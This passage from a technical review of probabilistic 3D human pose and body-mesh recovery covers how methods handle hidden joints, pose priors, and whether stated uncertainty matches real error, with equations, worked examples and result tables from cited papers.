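A sample can also place a hidden joint where the camera would have seen it. Distance to the true pose does not reveal this error. If a photograph does not show a man's left hand, the hand may be behind his back or in his pocket, but it is not in the empty air beside him. *Utilizing Uncertainty in 2D Pose Detectors for Probabilistic 3D Human Mesh Recovery* (Wehrbein, Rudolph and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing models often make this mistake. The best-of-100 error does not count these samples as long as another one is close to the truth. Tests of agreement with the image include only visible joints, and the misplaced joints even raise diversity scores.

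Wehrbein and colleagues argue that a flow trained on likelihood alone captures the distribution of possible poses poorly. Each training photograph has only one labelled pose. To learn that a hidden wrist could be in two places, the flow would need many nearly identical photographs with different labels, and 3D labels are scarce. 2D detectors learn from far more images, and their heatmaps often show several plausible places for a joint.

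The method therefore treats each heatmap as a probability distribution and draws 25 positions from it. It also draws 25 bodies from the flow, projects their joints into the image, and compares the two sets of points with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \overline{\varphi(s, s')} + \overline{\varphi(\hat s, \hat s')} - 2\,\overline{\varphi(s, \hat s)}$$

The $s$ are the flow's points, the $\hat s$ are the heatmap's, and each bar denotes an average over pairs. The function $\varphi$ is 1 for two identical points and falls towards 0 with distance. Suppose the heatmap is evenly split between two places, and $\varphi$ is 0.2 between the two places and 0.5 between either place and their midpoint. If the flow's points are also evenly split between the two places, the MMD is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. If they are all in one place, it is 1 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, and if they are all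 at the midpoint, it is 1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.6. In this example, the loss penalises averaging the two answers more than ignoring one of them.

A second loss uses the person's outline. If a hidden joint's sample falls outside the outline, the loss pulls it towards the nearest position inside the outline that was drawn from the heatmap. Where people overlap, the sample may lie inside the outline of anyone in the picture. The loss does not apply when an object hides the person, since the joint could then be anywhere behind the object.

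Starting from ProHMR, retrained on newer data, the researchers added one component at a time and measured the best of 100 samples on 3DPW:

| Model | Best of 100, MPJPE (mm) |
|---|---|
| ProHMR, retrained | 55.0 |
| + position of the person in the full photograph | 52.3 |
| + detected 2D pose as input | 49.5 |
| + a flow that can stretch space unevenly | 48.1 |
| + heatmap loss | 46.5 |
| + outline loss | 46.2 |

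The heatmap loss accounts for 1.6 mm of the 8.8 mm, and better inputs account for most of the rest. This modestly supports the claim about likelihood training, but the score used can favour the wrong spread.

The spread of the samples is more informative. In the retrained ProHMR, samples were on average 57.0 mm from their mean for visible joints and 74.0 mm for invisible ones. In the full model, the distances were 34.8 and 75.1 mm, so it distinguishes much more clearly between visible and invisible joints. Wehrbein and colleagues report that the old flow was particularly poor at keeping visible joints precise while varying the hidden ones, which is expected if its distribution always fills the same volume. The new flow avoids that restriction, but $z = 0$ then only approximates the most probable pose.

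To measure misplaced hidden joints, the researchers used 1,760 images from EMDB in which at least two joints were invisible. The share of samples inside the outline was 86.0% for the retrained ProHMR, 88.8% for the new model without the outline loss and 91.4% with it. The outline loss barely changed the best-of-100 error, which confirms that the usual score does not detect this kind of mistake. The test is lenient, though, because a hidden hand placed in front of the chest counts as inside the outline, although a hand there would be visible.

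Both losses provide incomplete supervision where occlusion is most severe. Heatmaps are two-dimensional, so they cannot show whether a forearm points towards the camera. Each heatmap covers one joint, so heatmaps do not show which elbow position belongs with which wrist position. The heatmap loss also does not apply to joints outside the cropped image, such as feet below its bottom edge.

### Choosing one answer

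An animation program or a robot usually needs one pose. The published errors for a single answer are much larger than those for the best sample:

| Model | Test | One answer (mm) | Best sample (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProHMR | 3DPW, PA-MPJPE | 59.8 | 52.4 (of 25) |
| MEGA, HRNet | 3DPW, MPJPE | 68.5 | 63.6 (of 25) |
| Wehrbein and colleagues | 3DPW, MPJPE | 62.2 | 46.2 (of 100) |
| FMPose | Human3.6M, MPJPE | 58.9 | 41.7 (of 200) |

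A user without the true pose cannot obtain the right-hand figures. Averaging the samples brings back the impossible in-between poses that sampling was meant to avoid. The diffusion lifters that did poorly under occlusion were scored on such averages. Taking the pose at zero is quick but can produce similar poses, as with the evenly balanced forearm.

Fiche and colleagues suggest choosing among the outputs by purpose. An animator could pick the best-looking body, and a sports analyst the one whose joints line up best with the image. A scoring network, as in the earlier model ScoreHypo, can automate the choice. But alignment with the image gives no information about a hidden wrist. A scoring network also uses the same photograph as the model that produced the samples, so it can't determine which of two poses is correct if both are equally likely given that photograph.

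A distribution has an advantage over a single answer when there is new evidence to combine it with. Kolotouros and colleagues used ProHMR's distribution to weigh candidate poses while fitting the body to detected 2D joints, which reduced the PA-MPJPE on 3DPW from 59.8 to 55.1 mm. The same kind of fitting with a general model of human poses that did not depend on the photograph raised SPIN's error from 59.2 to 66.5 mm. With several camera views of the same person, ProHMR's error on Human3.6M fell from 43.7 to 34.5 mm. Averaging the rotations from each view gave 35.2 mm, so most of that gain came from the extra views.

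Some programs can use all the answers instead of choosing one. For example, a robot arm can avoid every place where a hidden hand might be, if it draws enough samples to find them all. With 5 samples, a position with a probability of 20% is missing from the set a third of the time, and with 25 samples less than 1% of the time. More samples do not help if the model gives the true position almost no probability. On an older consumer graphics card, the ResNet-50 version of MEGA took 0.23 seconds to sample 16 bodies, compared with 0.03 seconds for its deterministic answer. Conformal methods can turn a set of samples into a region with a chosen coverage.

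## How priors keep hidden parts coherent

A model that samples several poses must learn from its training images how hidden limbs are usually arranged. Another approach puts this knowledge in a separate model, the prior, which describes plausible poses independently of any image. A fitting program then adjusts a parametric body model to fit both the image and the prior. The body model keeps a hidden forearm at its proper length and attached to the elbow, and the prior penalizes joint angles that people rarely adopt.

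### Balancing the image against the prior

Fitting usually starts from landmarks, such as the corner of the mouth or the tip of the elbow. For each landmark $k$, a network predicts a position $\mu_k$ in the image and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$, which it learns with the Gaussian loss described earlier. The program then searches for the pose θ that minimises

$$E(\theta) = \sum_k \frac{\lVert x_k(\theta) - \mu_k \rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2} - \log p(\theta)$$

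Here $x_k(\theta)$ is the point in the image where landmark $k$ of the body model would appear in pose $\theta$. The sum penalises distance from the predicted landmarks, and a large $\sigma_k$ reduces the penalty for missing an uncertain one. The last term, the prior, is large for poses that have low probability under $p(\theta)$. If the landmark errors are Gaussian and independent, the minimum is the most probable pose given the landmarks and the prior.

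The elbow shows how the balance works. Let 0 degrees mean a straight arm, and suppose the prior for the elbow is a Gaussian with a mean of 30 degrees and a standard deviation of 25. The network estimates 90 degrees with a standard deviation of $s$. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a weighted average:

$$\theta = \frac{90/s^2 + 30/25^2}{1/s^2 + 1/25^2}$$

The same weights also determine the posterior, the distribution of possible angles after the program combines the estimate with the prior. Its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{1/s^2 + 1/25^2}$.

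| Network's stated deviation | Weight on the network's estimate | Fitted angle | Posterior deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 96% | 87.7° | 4.9° |
| 25° | 50% | 60° | 17.7° |
| 50° | 20% | 42° | 22.4° |

The prior barely changes the estimate when the standard deviation is 5 degrees, as for a visible elbow, but at 50 degrees the fitted angle is much closer to the prior's mean.

The prior can correct a bad estimate only if the network also predicts that the estimate is uncertain. Suppose a bag hides an elbow that is really bent by 30 degrees, and the network wrongly predicts 90 degrees with a deviation of 5. The fitted angle is again 87.7 degrees, even though the prior's mean was right. The posterior deviation of 4.9 degrees is also far too small, since the true angle is almost 12 deviations away.

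### Why the prior has to cover the whole pose

A separate prior for each joint would allow poses that people never adopt. A prior over the whole pose can also use the visible parts of the body to predict the hidden ones. For example, people carrying a box usually bend both elbows by a similar amount. Suppose each elbow's bend has a mean of 30 degrees and a standard deviation of 25, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two. If the right elbow is visible at 80 degrees, the best estimate for the hidden left elbow rises from 30 to 70 degrees, and its standard deviation falls from 25 to 15.

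If a hidden arm is usually in one of two positions, the prior needs two peaks, because a single Gaussian would favour their average. Even then, the fitting program improves its estimate in small steps from a starting point, so it may stop at whichever peak is nearer. The resulting arm looks realistic, but the output doesn't show that the other position was just as likely.

### Dense landmarks on the face

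*3D Face Reconstruction with Dense Landmarks* (Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues, 2022) used this design to reconstruct heads. Most face trackers at the time located 68 landmarks, while this network predicts 703. They cover the whole head, including the ears, eyeballs and teeth. For each landmark, the network predicts a position and a single standard deviation for both image directions.

The researchers trained the network only on 100,000 computer-generated faces. Human annotators cannot consistently mark landmarks on the back of a head or under hair, but a rendering program has their exact positions. The network can therefore learn how much uncertainty to predict for hidden landmarks from its errors on them. In the published pictures, it predicts larger deviations for landmarks behind hair, hands and clothing.

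The fitting program uses only the landmarks, not the image. Its prior for head shape comes from a library of 3D scans. Other penalties discourage strong expressions, rotation of the neck and eyes, sudden movement between video frames, and skin that passes through the teeth or eyeballs. If a hand covers a shouting mouth and the landmarks there have large deviations, the expression penalty will tend to close the mouth.

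In one of two tests of the use of uncertainty, Wood and colleagues trained the landmark network with squared error instead of the Gaussian loss. The average landmark error, relative to the size of the face, rose from 3.03 to 3.30 (9%) on the common images of 300W, a standard face dataset, and from 4.80 to 5.12 (7%) on its challenging images, which include occluded faces. The benefit of the Gaussian loss was therefore not specific to difficult faces.

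Second, they left the network unchanged but gave every landmark the same deviation during fitting. The errors below are distances between the fitted faces and 3D scans from the NoW benchmark:

| Landmarks used in the fit | Median error (mm) | Mean error (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 320 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 703 | 0.95 | 1.17 |
| 703, all with the same deviation | 1.02 | 1.26 |

Ignoring the predicted deviations reduced accuracy slightly more than using fewer than half the landmarks did. The table does not list errors for occluded faces separately, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from giving hidden landmarks less weight.

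### From faces to whole bodies

Hewitt and colleagues' *Look Ma, no markers* (2024) extended the method to the body and hands. One network predicts 1,428 landmarks on the whole body, and another predicts 141 on each hand. A third predicts 744 on the face. All three were trained only on computer-generated images. The body network also predicts joint rotations and body shape directly, which gives the fitting program a starting point.

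Body poses vary much more than facial expressions, so simple penalties are not enough. Hewitt and colleagues trained one normalising flow on recorded body poses and another on hand poses. ProHMR uses the same type of model to sample poses, but these flows do not depend on the photograph. They compute how probable a pose is, and the fitting program uses the negative logarithm of that probability as the pose penalty.

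With several cameras, the predicted deviations let the camera with the clearest view of a limb count most. With one camera, they let the prior have more influence on hidden limbs. Hewitt and colleagues measured the effect of each component by removing it. All values, including the surface error PVE, are in millimetres:

| Version | EHF, PVE | EHF, PVE after Procrustes alignment | Human3.6M, one camera, MPJPE | Human3.6M, four cameras, MPJPE |
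|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 51.0 | 34.2 | 56.2 | 27.9 |
| Same deviation for every landmark | 67.4 | 37.0 | 59.6 | 32.9 |
| No pose prior | – | – | 56.5 | 27.9 |
| Network's estimate without fitting | 61.7 | 49.3 | 66.6 | – |
| Fitting from a standard pose | 105.5 | 100.1 | 92.8 | 28.7 |

On EHF, a set of 100 studio photographs of one person, fitting with equal deviations gave a larger PVE than no fitting. Hewitt and colleagues attribute this to badly located landmarks interfering with the optimisation. Procrustes alignment reduces the difference between the full method and the version with equal deviations from 16.4 to 2.8 mm, so most of the extra error was in the body's overall orientation or size.

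Removing the pose prior hardly changed the error on Human3.6M, but that dataset has little occlusion, so it is a weak test of how well the prior places hidden limbs. The version without the pose prior also still had a kind of prior, because the fit starts from the body network's estimate, and Hewitt and colleagues note that this network seems to have learned which poses are likely. If the landmarks on a hidden arm have large deviations, little in the image moves the arm away from that estimate. A test on hidden limbs alone, with and without the explicit prior, would show whether it adds anything.

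The method's accuracy is now largely outdated. By 2024, Multi-HMR, which predicts bodies directly without fitting, had a PVE of 42.0 mm on EHF. But a fitting program can still add cameras or measurements without retraining, which most direct regressors cannot do.

### When many landmarks repeat one guess

The objective adds up landmark errors as if they were independent. But if a table hides a hand, all 141 landmarks on it depend on roughly the same guess about where the hand is. Suppose this guess is uncertain by 20 pixels and the network correctly gives every landmark a deviation of 20. The fitting program treats them as 141 separate measurements, so the hand's overall position gets a deviation of only 20/√141 ≈ 1.7 pixels. The landmarks can then outweigh the prior, as the overconfident elbow estimate did.

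CLUE avoids a similar mistake by treating the surface points around a joint as moving together. Hewitt and colleagues instead multiply the pose prior by hand-set weights, which may partly compensate, and they acknowledge that tuning such terms can be cumbersome. A fixed weight cannot be right for both a visible hand, whose landmarks provide mostly separate evidence, and a hidden one, whose landmarks repeat a single guess.

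### A diffusion model as the prior

*DPoser-X* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the flow with a diffusion model for the body, hands and face. The body model was trained on motion-capture recordings, without photographs. During fitting, the program adds a little random noise to the current pose, and the diffusion model removes it in a single step. A penalty then pulls the pose towards the cleaned version. A typical pose changes little in this process, so the pull is weak. If an elbow bends backwards, the cleaned version looks more normal, so the pull is stronger.

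The amount of noise sets the strength of the prior, and the best amount depends on the quality of the evidence. Lu and colleagues tested this on moving bodies whose recorded joint positions they had corrupted. With errors of 40 mm, the lightest noise setting gave an MPJPE of 19.8 mm and the heaviest gave 22.1 mm. With errors of 100 mm, the lightest setting gave 36.1 mm and a heavier one gave 33.2 mm. In the elbow example, the stated deviation automatically adjusts the balance between the prior and the evidence for each joint. Lu and colleagues instead choose a range of noise levels for each task, so every image in a task gets the same range whether or not a limb is hidden.

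### Completing hands and limbs

One of the tests scores visible and hidden joints separately. Lu and colleagues took exact 3D hand poses, removed 60% of the joint positions and fitted a hand model to the rest. In a second version, they kept only the five fingertips. VPoser and NRDF are older learned priors, and the simplest prior just penalises distance from the average pose. The errors are in millimetres:

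| Prior | Visible joints, 60% removed | Hidden joints, 60% removed | Hidden joints, only fingertips known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 14.46 | 4.00 |
| Average pose | 0.84 | 13.84 | 3.58 |
| VPoser | 0.37 | 13.10 | 4.35 |
| NRDF | 0.11 | 13.92 | 3.95 |
| DPoser | 0.06 | 5.15 | 2.40 |

When 60% of the joints were missing, the older priors hardly helped with the hidden joints, while DPoser reduced the error on those joints by almost two thirds. The average-pose prior also made the visible joints 12 times less accurate, because it pulled every finger towards the average. When the fingertips were known, VPoser did worse on the hidden joints than no prior.

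By contrast, the choice of prior made little difference when most of the body was visible. When Lu and colleagues fitted bodies to the EHF photographs from scratch, the PA-MPJPE was 56.1 mm with DPoser and between 57.3 and 58.3 mm with five older priors. The pose prior also had a small effect in Hewitt and colleagues' tests. A benchmark of mostly visible people is therefore a weak test of how well a prior completes hidden limbs.

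Another test removed one whole hand and asked for ten completions of it. The data came from ARCTIC, in which people handle objects with both hands, and BEAT2, in which they gesture while speaking. These are surface errors in millimetres:

| Prior | ARCTIC, closest of 10 | ARCTIC, average | BEAT2, closest of 10 | BEAT2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPoser-X | 37.3 | 43.2 | 27.5 | 35.5 |
| DPoser-X, separate models for each part | 25.5 | 36.9 | 22.0 | 33.4 |
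| DPoser-X, joint model | 21.8 | 31.0 | 15.9 | 25.9 |

The joint model learned how the two hands and the body move together, so it could predict the missing hand from the visible one. That lowered the average error by 5.9 mm on ARCTIC and 7.5 mm on BEAT2, compared with separate models for the body, hands and face. Both datasets also supplied training data, so the gain might be smaller for unfamiliar activities.

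Completing larger missing parts is harder. In a test on bodies with missing parts, the closest completion had an average surface error of 38.8 mm, but a typical one had an error of 78.3 mm. Even completions with large errors may look like natural poses.

### Earlier frames as a prior

A video can provide a prior specific to one person at one moment. If a walker's arm passes behind a tree, its movement just beforehand is a better guide to its position than the average arm position. *MoPO* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) builds this idea into a model for recovering bodies from video.

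To decide which joints are hidden, MoPO combines a 2D detector's confidence in the current frame with the confidence in earlier frames. It treats a joint as hidden if the result is below 0.6. A small network takes the 3D joint positions from the previous 16 frames and predicts how they will continue. MoPO replaces the hidden joints with these predictions and keeps the visible ones. It then combines the completed skeleton with image features to estimate the SMPL pose and shape.

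Unlike variance-weighted fitting, this method switches abruptly between the image and the prior. It keeps a detected position at a confidence of 0.61 but discards it at 0.59. The completed positions also become input for later predictions. If a joint stays hidden for more than 16 frames, about half a second at 30 frames per second, the predictor's only input about that joint is its own earlier output, so its errors could build up.

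On 3DPW-OC, the part of 3DPW in which objects hide people, MoPO had an MPJPE of 64.9 mm, compared with 70.9 mm for DPMesh, a single-image model from 2024. 3DOH contains still images, so Tang and colleagues repeated each one to make a video without movement. MoPO's advantage over DPMesh shrank from 6.0 to 1.4 mm on these videos, as one would expect if motion provided most of the benefit. In crowded scenes from 3DPW, MoPO's error was slightly larger than DPMesh's (82.1 mm compared with 79.9 mm). Tang and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate 2D poses in almost all of those frames.

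On the full 3DPW test set, MoPO's error was 60.6 mm, only 0.2 mm lower than that of WHAM, an earlier video model. The released version of SAM 3D Body had a lower error, 56.0 mm, using single images, but unlike MoPO, it had trained on part of 3DPW.

Removing parts of MoPO shows how much the method depends on knowing which joints are hidden:

| Version | 3DPW, MPJPE (mm) | 3DPW-OC, MPJPE (mm) |
|---|---|---|
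| No completion | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| Completion, using confidence from the current frame only | 67.1 | 81.1 |
| Completion, using confidence from current and earlier frames | 60.6 | 64.9 |

On the occluded images, completion with the simpler detector was worse than no completion. Replacing the wrong joints discards good evidence, and failing to detect a hidden joint leaves a bad position in the history that the predictor uses.

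Completion with the full detector also helped more on the whole dataset (15.2 mm) than on its occluded part (11.9 mm). If completion only filled in hidden limbs, it would probably help more on the occluded part. The motion predictor may also be correcting noisy positions of visible joints, so the improvement isn't a pure measure of how well MoPO handles occlusion.

### Repainting the person before estimating the pose

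SAM-Body4D uses video differently, restoring the hidden regions of a person before it runs SAM 3D Body. The body estimator does not need to change, and its input shows more of the person than the original frame does.

In this design, the prior is in the model that restores the missing regions. The restored arm can look as clear as a real one even if it is in the wrong place. A later network that predicts uncertainty from the repaired image may therefore assign the arm a small deviation, and the elbow prior had no effect in that case. Giving the later network a map of the restored regions would let it increase its uncertainty there.

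### Known body size and extra cameras

Users sometimes know something that the photograph does not show, such as a person's height. A person 1.6 metres tall at a distance of 4 metres appears the same height as a person 1.8 metres tall at 4.5 metres. A user who knows the person's height can therefore work out the distance.

CondiMen (2025) accepts such information at run time, either a known body shape or additional views, and uses it to narrow the range of possible bodies without retraining. In the elbow example, suppose the first camera gives 90 degrees with a deviation of 50, and a second camera with a clear view gives 80 degrees with a deviation of 5. Combining both estimates with the prior gives 78.2 degrees with a deviation of 4.9. The prior had pulled the first camera's estimate down to 42 degrees, but it has little effect once a camera has a clear view of the elbow.

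Hewitt and colleagues' results support this. With four cameras, removing the pose prior did not change the error on Human3.6M, while ignoring the predicted deviations raised it by 5.0 mm. When they added the person's height to a single-camera fit on EHF, the PVE was 43.1 mm without pelvis alignment. The paper doesn't report the unaligned PVE without the height, so the exact benefit isn't clear.

### Plausible but wrong completions

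The main objection to priors is that they make errors harder to notice. A fit to bad landmarks may produce a twisted arm that anyone would reject, but adding a prior may turn it into a relaxed arm in the wrong place. Hewitt and colleagues describe a case of this in video, where their program can ignore frames in which the landmarks are too uncertain and fill the gap from the frames on either side. The motion looks smooth but is less accurate in those frames. If a woman's hand is on the table before and after the gap, the program will leave it there, even if she scratched her nose in between.

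A prior can also pull unusual poses towards common ones. In the elbow example, suppose the hidden elbow is bent by 90 degrees and the network predicts exactly that, but with a deviation of 50. The fit then moves the estimate 48 degrees away from the correct angle. This trade-off is reasonable if most hidden elbows are nearly straight, but bad for a climber or a violinist, whose elbows are often sharply bent.

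Lu and colleagues refined the output of MICA, an accurate face-shape network, with different priors. A penalty on distance from the average face raised the median error by 10%, and so did VPoser, which also favours typical examples. Refinement without a prior left the error almost unchanged, and DPoser lowered it by 3%. A better model of natural variation can therefore avoid much of the pull towards the average. But they also show that too much noise makes DPoser replace a good pose with a plausible but unrelated one. SAM 3D Body smooths unusual body shapes, as described earlier, which suggests that a network without a separate fitting step can also be biased towards the average.

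Supporters of probabilistic methods can reply that the posterior should show how much of an answer comes from the prior. The posterior deviation is 4.9 degrees when the elbow is clearly visible, but 22.4 degrees, close to the prior's 25, when the estimate comes mostly from the prior. An animator would then know to check the second estimate by hand.

This reply works only if the program calculates the spread correctly. The fits by Wood and colleagues and by Hewitt and colleagues return a single pose, the one with the lowest objective. The curvature of the objective around that pose would give an approximate deviation (for the elbow, it gives the exact one), but it would miss a second peak elsewhere in the distribution.

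The spread could also be too narrow because the program counts the same information twice. A network trained on ordinary photographs has already learned that hidden elbows average 30 degrees with a standard deviation of 25, so it may predict those values. If the program then multiplies this prediction by a prior with the same mean and deviation, the posterior deviation falls to 17.7 degrees without any new evidence about the elbow. A 90% interval would then contain the true angle only about three quarters of the time.

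Even when a prior has the correct spread for the population, its intervals can consistently miss the true angle for particular people. With no evidence about the elbow, the prior's 90% interval runs from about −11 to 71 degrees. If the prior matches the population, that interval contains the elbow angles of nine in ten people, but it never contains the angle of someone whose elbow is permanently bent at 90 degrees.

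### Measuring the spread of completions

Among the newer priors, DPoser-X has the results that come closest to testing the reply, because they include several completions of the same missing part. On ARCTIC, its completions of a missing hand were about twice as far apart as VPoser-X's. Lu and colleagues interpret this diversity as a sign that the model reflects the uncertainty of the task.

Their other experiments show that diversity isn't enough, because a wider spread can come from less realistic or less accurate poses. When they generated whole bodies with a deliberately crude procedure of only 10 steps, the average distance between poses rose from 14.3 to 19.0, but the share of realistic poses fell from 72% to 10%. When they used ten denoising steps instead of one to complete missing body parts, the completions became more diverse but less accurate, with the average error rising from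 78.3 to 87.4 mm.

The fitting method behind DPoser-X also has a theoretical problem, because it assumes that the posterior has almost no spread and searches for a single pose in each run. Repeated runs can end in different poses because the random noise differs, but the method doesn't guarantee that each pose appears in proportion to its probability. For MoPO, Tang and colleagues report a single answer and no spread.

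Pierzchlewicz and colleagues did test the size of the spread. Their cGNF model, which acts as a prior when it receives no joints, was much better calibrated on occluded joints than the earlier flow. This supports the idea that a model can roughly estimate how uncertain its prediction of a hidden limb should be. But their test combined common and unusual poses in one figure, so good calibration on common poses could hide failures on the rare ones, which a prior is most likely to distort.

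Motion-capture data would allow a more direct test. Researchers could remove one arm from each recorded pose, generate a few hundred completions, and count how often the real arm lies within the model's 90% region, separately for common poses and for the rarest tenth. If the region contained the real arm in 90% of the common poses but only half of the rare ones, the prior would be pulling unusual poses towards common ones, and the model's uncertainty estimates for those poses would be too low.

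## Whether stated uncertainty matches real error

An error bar of 20 mm is useful only if the real errors are about that large. Researchers rarely know the true positions of hidden joints outside studios and computer-generated scenes, so some studies compare predictions with image labels or another sensor's measurements instead.

### Heatmap peaks as confidence scores

Programs often use the peak value of a joint's heatmap as a confidence score. Gu, Chen and Yao (2023), in *On the Calibration of Human Pose Estimation*, showed why this score is a poor guide to accuracy.

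During training, the target heatmap is a bump of height 1 at the labelled position, with a fixed width $w$, often 2 pixels. Squared error favours the average of the possible targets. If the true position is uncertain by a standard deviation of σ, the average bump is wider and lower than each target. The usual accuracy score for 2D joints, object keypoint similarity (OKS), is 1 for a perfect position and falls towards 0 with distance. How fast it falls depends on a tolerance $t$, which is larger for bigger people and for joints that annotators place less consistently. For an ideal network,

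$$\text{peak height} = \frac{w^2}{w^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{expected OKS} = \frac{t^2}{t^2+\sigma^2}$$

The peak height depends on σ but not on the tolerance. Suppose the eye of a small figure has a σ of 1 pixel and a tolerance of 1 pixel, which gives a peak of 0.8 but an expected OKS of only 0.5. If the hip of a large figure has a σ of 2 pixels and a tolerance of 6 pixels, the peak is 0.5 and the expected OKS is 0.9. The eye gets the higher confidence, although the hip will probably have the higher OKS.

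Gu and colleagues corrected this in two ways. The first method predicts the size of the body and uses it in the formula for expected OKS. The second, CCNet, is a small network that takes the internal features of an already trained pose network as input and learns to predict each joint's OKS and visibility. Neither method changes the predicted joint positions. The table gives average precision on COCO, a standard photograph dataset, for a heatmap network and for a regression network that predicts its own σ. Average precision is higher when the most confident poses are also the most accurate.

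| Confidence score | Heatmap network | Regression network |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every pose | 67.5 | 67.2 |
| Original | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| Corrected for predicted body size | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| CCNet | 73.3 | 73.6 |
| Perfect ranking | 75.6 | 75.4 |

CCNet closed between a quarter and a half of the gap to a perfect ranking. When Gu and colleagues used its scores to weight 2D joints while fitting a 3D body, MPJPE on 3DPW fell slightly, from 100.5 to 99.7 mm.

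In another test, CCNet's confidence fell along with the OKS as a growing patch of blur covered a wrist. This shows the score responds to lost evidence, but a blurred patch is a much simpler occluder than a table or another person. Most of the other tests measure only ranking, so they don't establish that a score of 0.8 corresponds to an OKS of 0.8.

### Confidence intervals for patients' movements

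Clinicians need to know how accurate a measurement is for one patient on one day, as well as the system's average accuracy. *Biomechanical Reconstruction with Confidence Intervals from Multiview Markerless Motion Capture* (Cotton and Sinz, 2025) addresses this with recordings from 8 to 12 synchronised cameras, mostly of people in rehabilitation.

In each camera's image, a detector locates 87 points on the body. A biomechanical model describes the pose by 40 numbers, six for the position and orientation of the pelvis and 34 for the joints. For every moment of a recording, a network outputs a Gaussian distribution over these 40 numbers, including correlations between them. This distribution, $q$, approximates the posterior over poses given all the detected points. Training adjusts $q$ to maximise

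$$H(q) + E_{\theta \sim q}\big[\log p(\theta) + \log p(\text{detected points} \mid \theta)\big]$$

The entropy $H(q)$ is larger for a wider distribution. The last term rewards poses whose points project near the detected ones in each camera. If many cameras see a knee clearly and their detections are consistent, a wide distribution would include many poses that miss the detected points, so $q$ becomes narrow. If no camera sees the knee well, little counteracts the entropy term and $q$ stays wide. The prior $p(\theta)$ treats all poses within the joint limits as equally likely. Cotton and Sinz avoided a prior based on common poses because many of their patients move in uncommon ways.

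The detector gives each point a quality score but not a calibrated error size, so the method learns how the score relates to the error while it fits the poses. Researchers can then add the pose uncertainty to the detector's noise and test whether the detected points fall within the predicted distances.

This test could miss a serious mistake. Suppose uncertainty about a patient's pose contributes 4 pixels of error to the ankle's position in the image, and detector noise contributes 1 pixel. The total is √(4² + 1²) ≈ 4.1 pixels. A model that assigns 1 pixel to the pose and 4 to the detector has the same total, so it looks calibrated even though its pose intervals are four times too narrow.

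Cotton and Sinz guard against this by limiting the detector noise that the model may count in the test. With a limit of 1 pixel, the mistaken model's total falls to 1.4 pixels, and the test reveals that it is overconfident. They also test only the 5% of points with the best quality scores, whose detected positions should be closest to the truth. They computed the ECE for 2,957 recordings of 264 people:

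| Largest detector noise allowed | Median ECE | 95th percentile of ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 1 pixel | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 2 pixels | 0.0005 | 0.095 |

Whether the intervals are too narrow depends on how accurate the best detections are. If those detections were exact, the first row would show that the intervals are much too narrow. But most recordings look well calibrated if the detections have 1 or 2 pixels of noise, which is plausible for a good detector.

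The median of 0.0005 is also surprisingly low. Even a perfectly calibrated model would usually have a higher ECE by chance unless the test included roughly 400,000 independent points per recording, which is probably far more than it did. One possible explanation is that the calculation penalised intervals that were too narrow but not those that were too wide.

### What the cameras reveal about occlusion

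The method's intervals widen when views are missing. In one published recording, they are narrow while a patient crosses the room and very wide near its edge, where occlusions interrupt the tracking. Removing cameras also widened them. The median changed only slightly, but Cotton and Sinz chose moments when the person was in view of both remaining cameras, so this comparison left out the worst cases.

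In 131 of the 2,957 recordings, the typical 95% distance was more than a metre. Cotton and Sinz attribute most of these cases to heavy occlusion or faulty camera calibration. A clinician who saw an interval this wide would know to repeat the recording.

However, a wide interval can still be too wide or too narrow. The ECE test uses the points with the best quality scores, and few of these are likely to belong to hidden joints, so it provides little evidence about calibration where occlusion is most severe. The test also compares the model with the detections used to fit it, not with independent measurements. If the detector places the hip 15 mm too far forward in every view, the detections are consistent across cameras, and the interval can be narrow but miss the hip's true position.

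Cotton and Sinz acknowledge this limitation. Their synthetic tests also showed that errors in the camera model can cause overconfidence. Ideally, they would compare the results with X-ray video from two directions, which shows the bones themselves. Skin markers would provide another check, but skin moves relative to bone.

*Calibrated Uncertainty for Trustworthy Clinical Gait Analysis* (2026) has since provided part of the missing comparison by testing the probabilistic method against a walkway with sensors that measure where the feet land. The method's estimates of step and stride length were accurate, and their stated uncertainty was well calibrated. Recordings with more stated uncertainty had larger errors.

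The leg joint angles, apart from the sideways tilt of the pelvis, were well calibrated only after allowing for a constant offset for each participant. If the system always reported a woman's knee as 6 degrees more bent than it is, with a σ of 2 degrees, it could still accurately measure how much her knee bends during a step. But a 95% interval for the angle itself would nearly always miss the true angle. The walkway also can't be used to check estimates for a hidden arm.

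*SkelSplat* (2025), another multi-camera method, counts how many measured joint positions lie within one, two and three predicted standard deviations of its estimates. Coverage was lower for hands, elbows and ankles, which are often hidden, than for other joints, both in the original images and in images with added occlusion. Even with several cameras, the error bars were not equally reliable across the body.

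### Split conformal prediction

If the error bars are the wrong size, researchers can correct them after training without changing the network. Split conformal prediction does this by measuring errors on labelled images that the network has never seen. For a wrist and a target of 90%, the steps are:

1. Set aside 99 photographs in which the true wrist position is known.
2. Run the trained network on them and record the distance between each predicted wrist and the true one.
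3. Sort the 99 distances and find the 90th smallest, for example 120 mm.
4. For each new photograph, draw a sphere with a radius of 120 mm around the predicted wrist.

The sphere contains the true wrist with a probability of at least 90% if the new photograph comes from the same source as the others. In that case, its unknown error is equally likely to have any of the 100 places in a sorted list of that error and the 99 known errors. If it has one of the first 90 places, it is no larger than 120 mm.

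In general, with $n$ held-out errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the radius is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 90% target needs at least 9 held-out errors, and a 99.99% target needs at least 9,999. The coverage probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so for one set of 99 photographs, the actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

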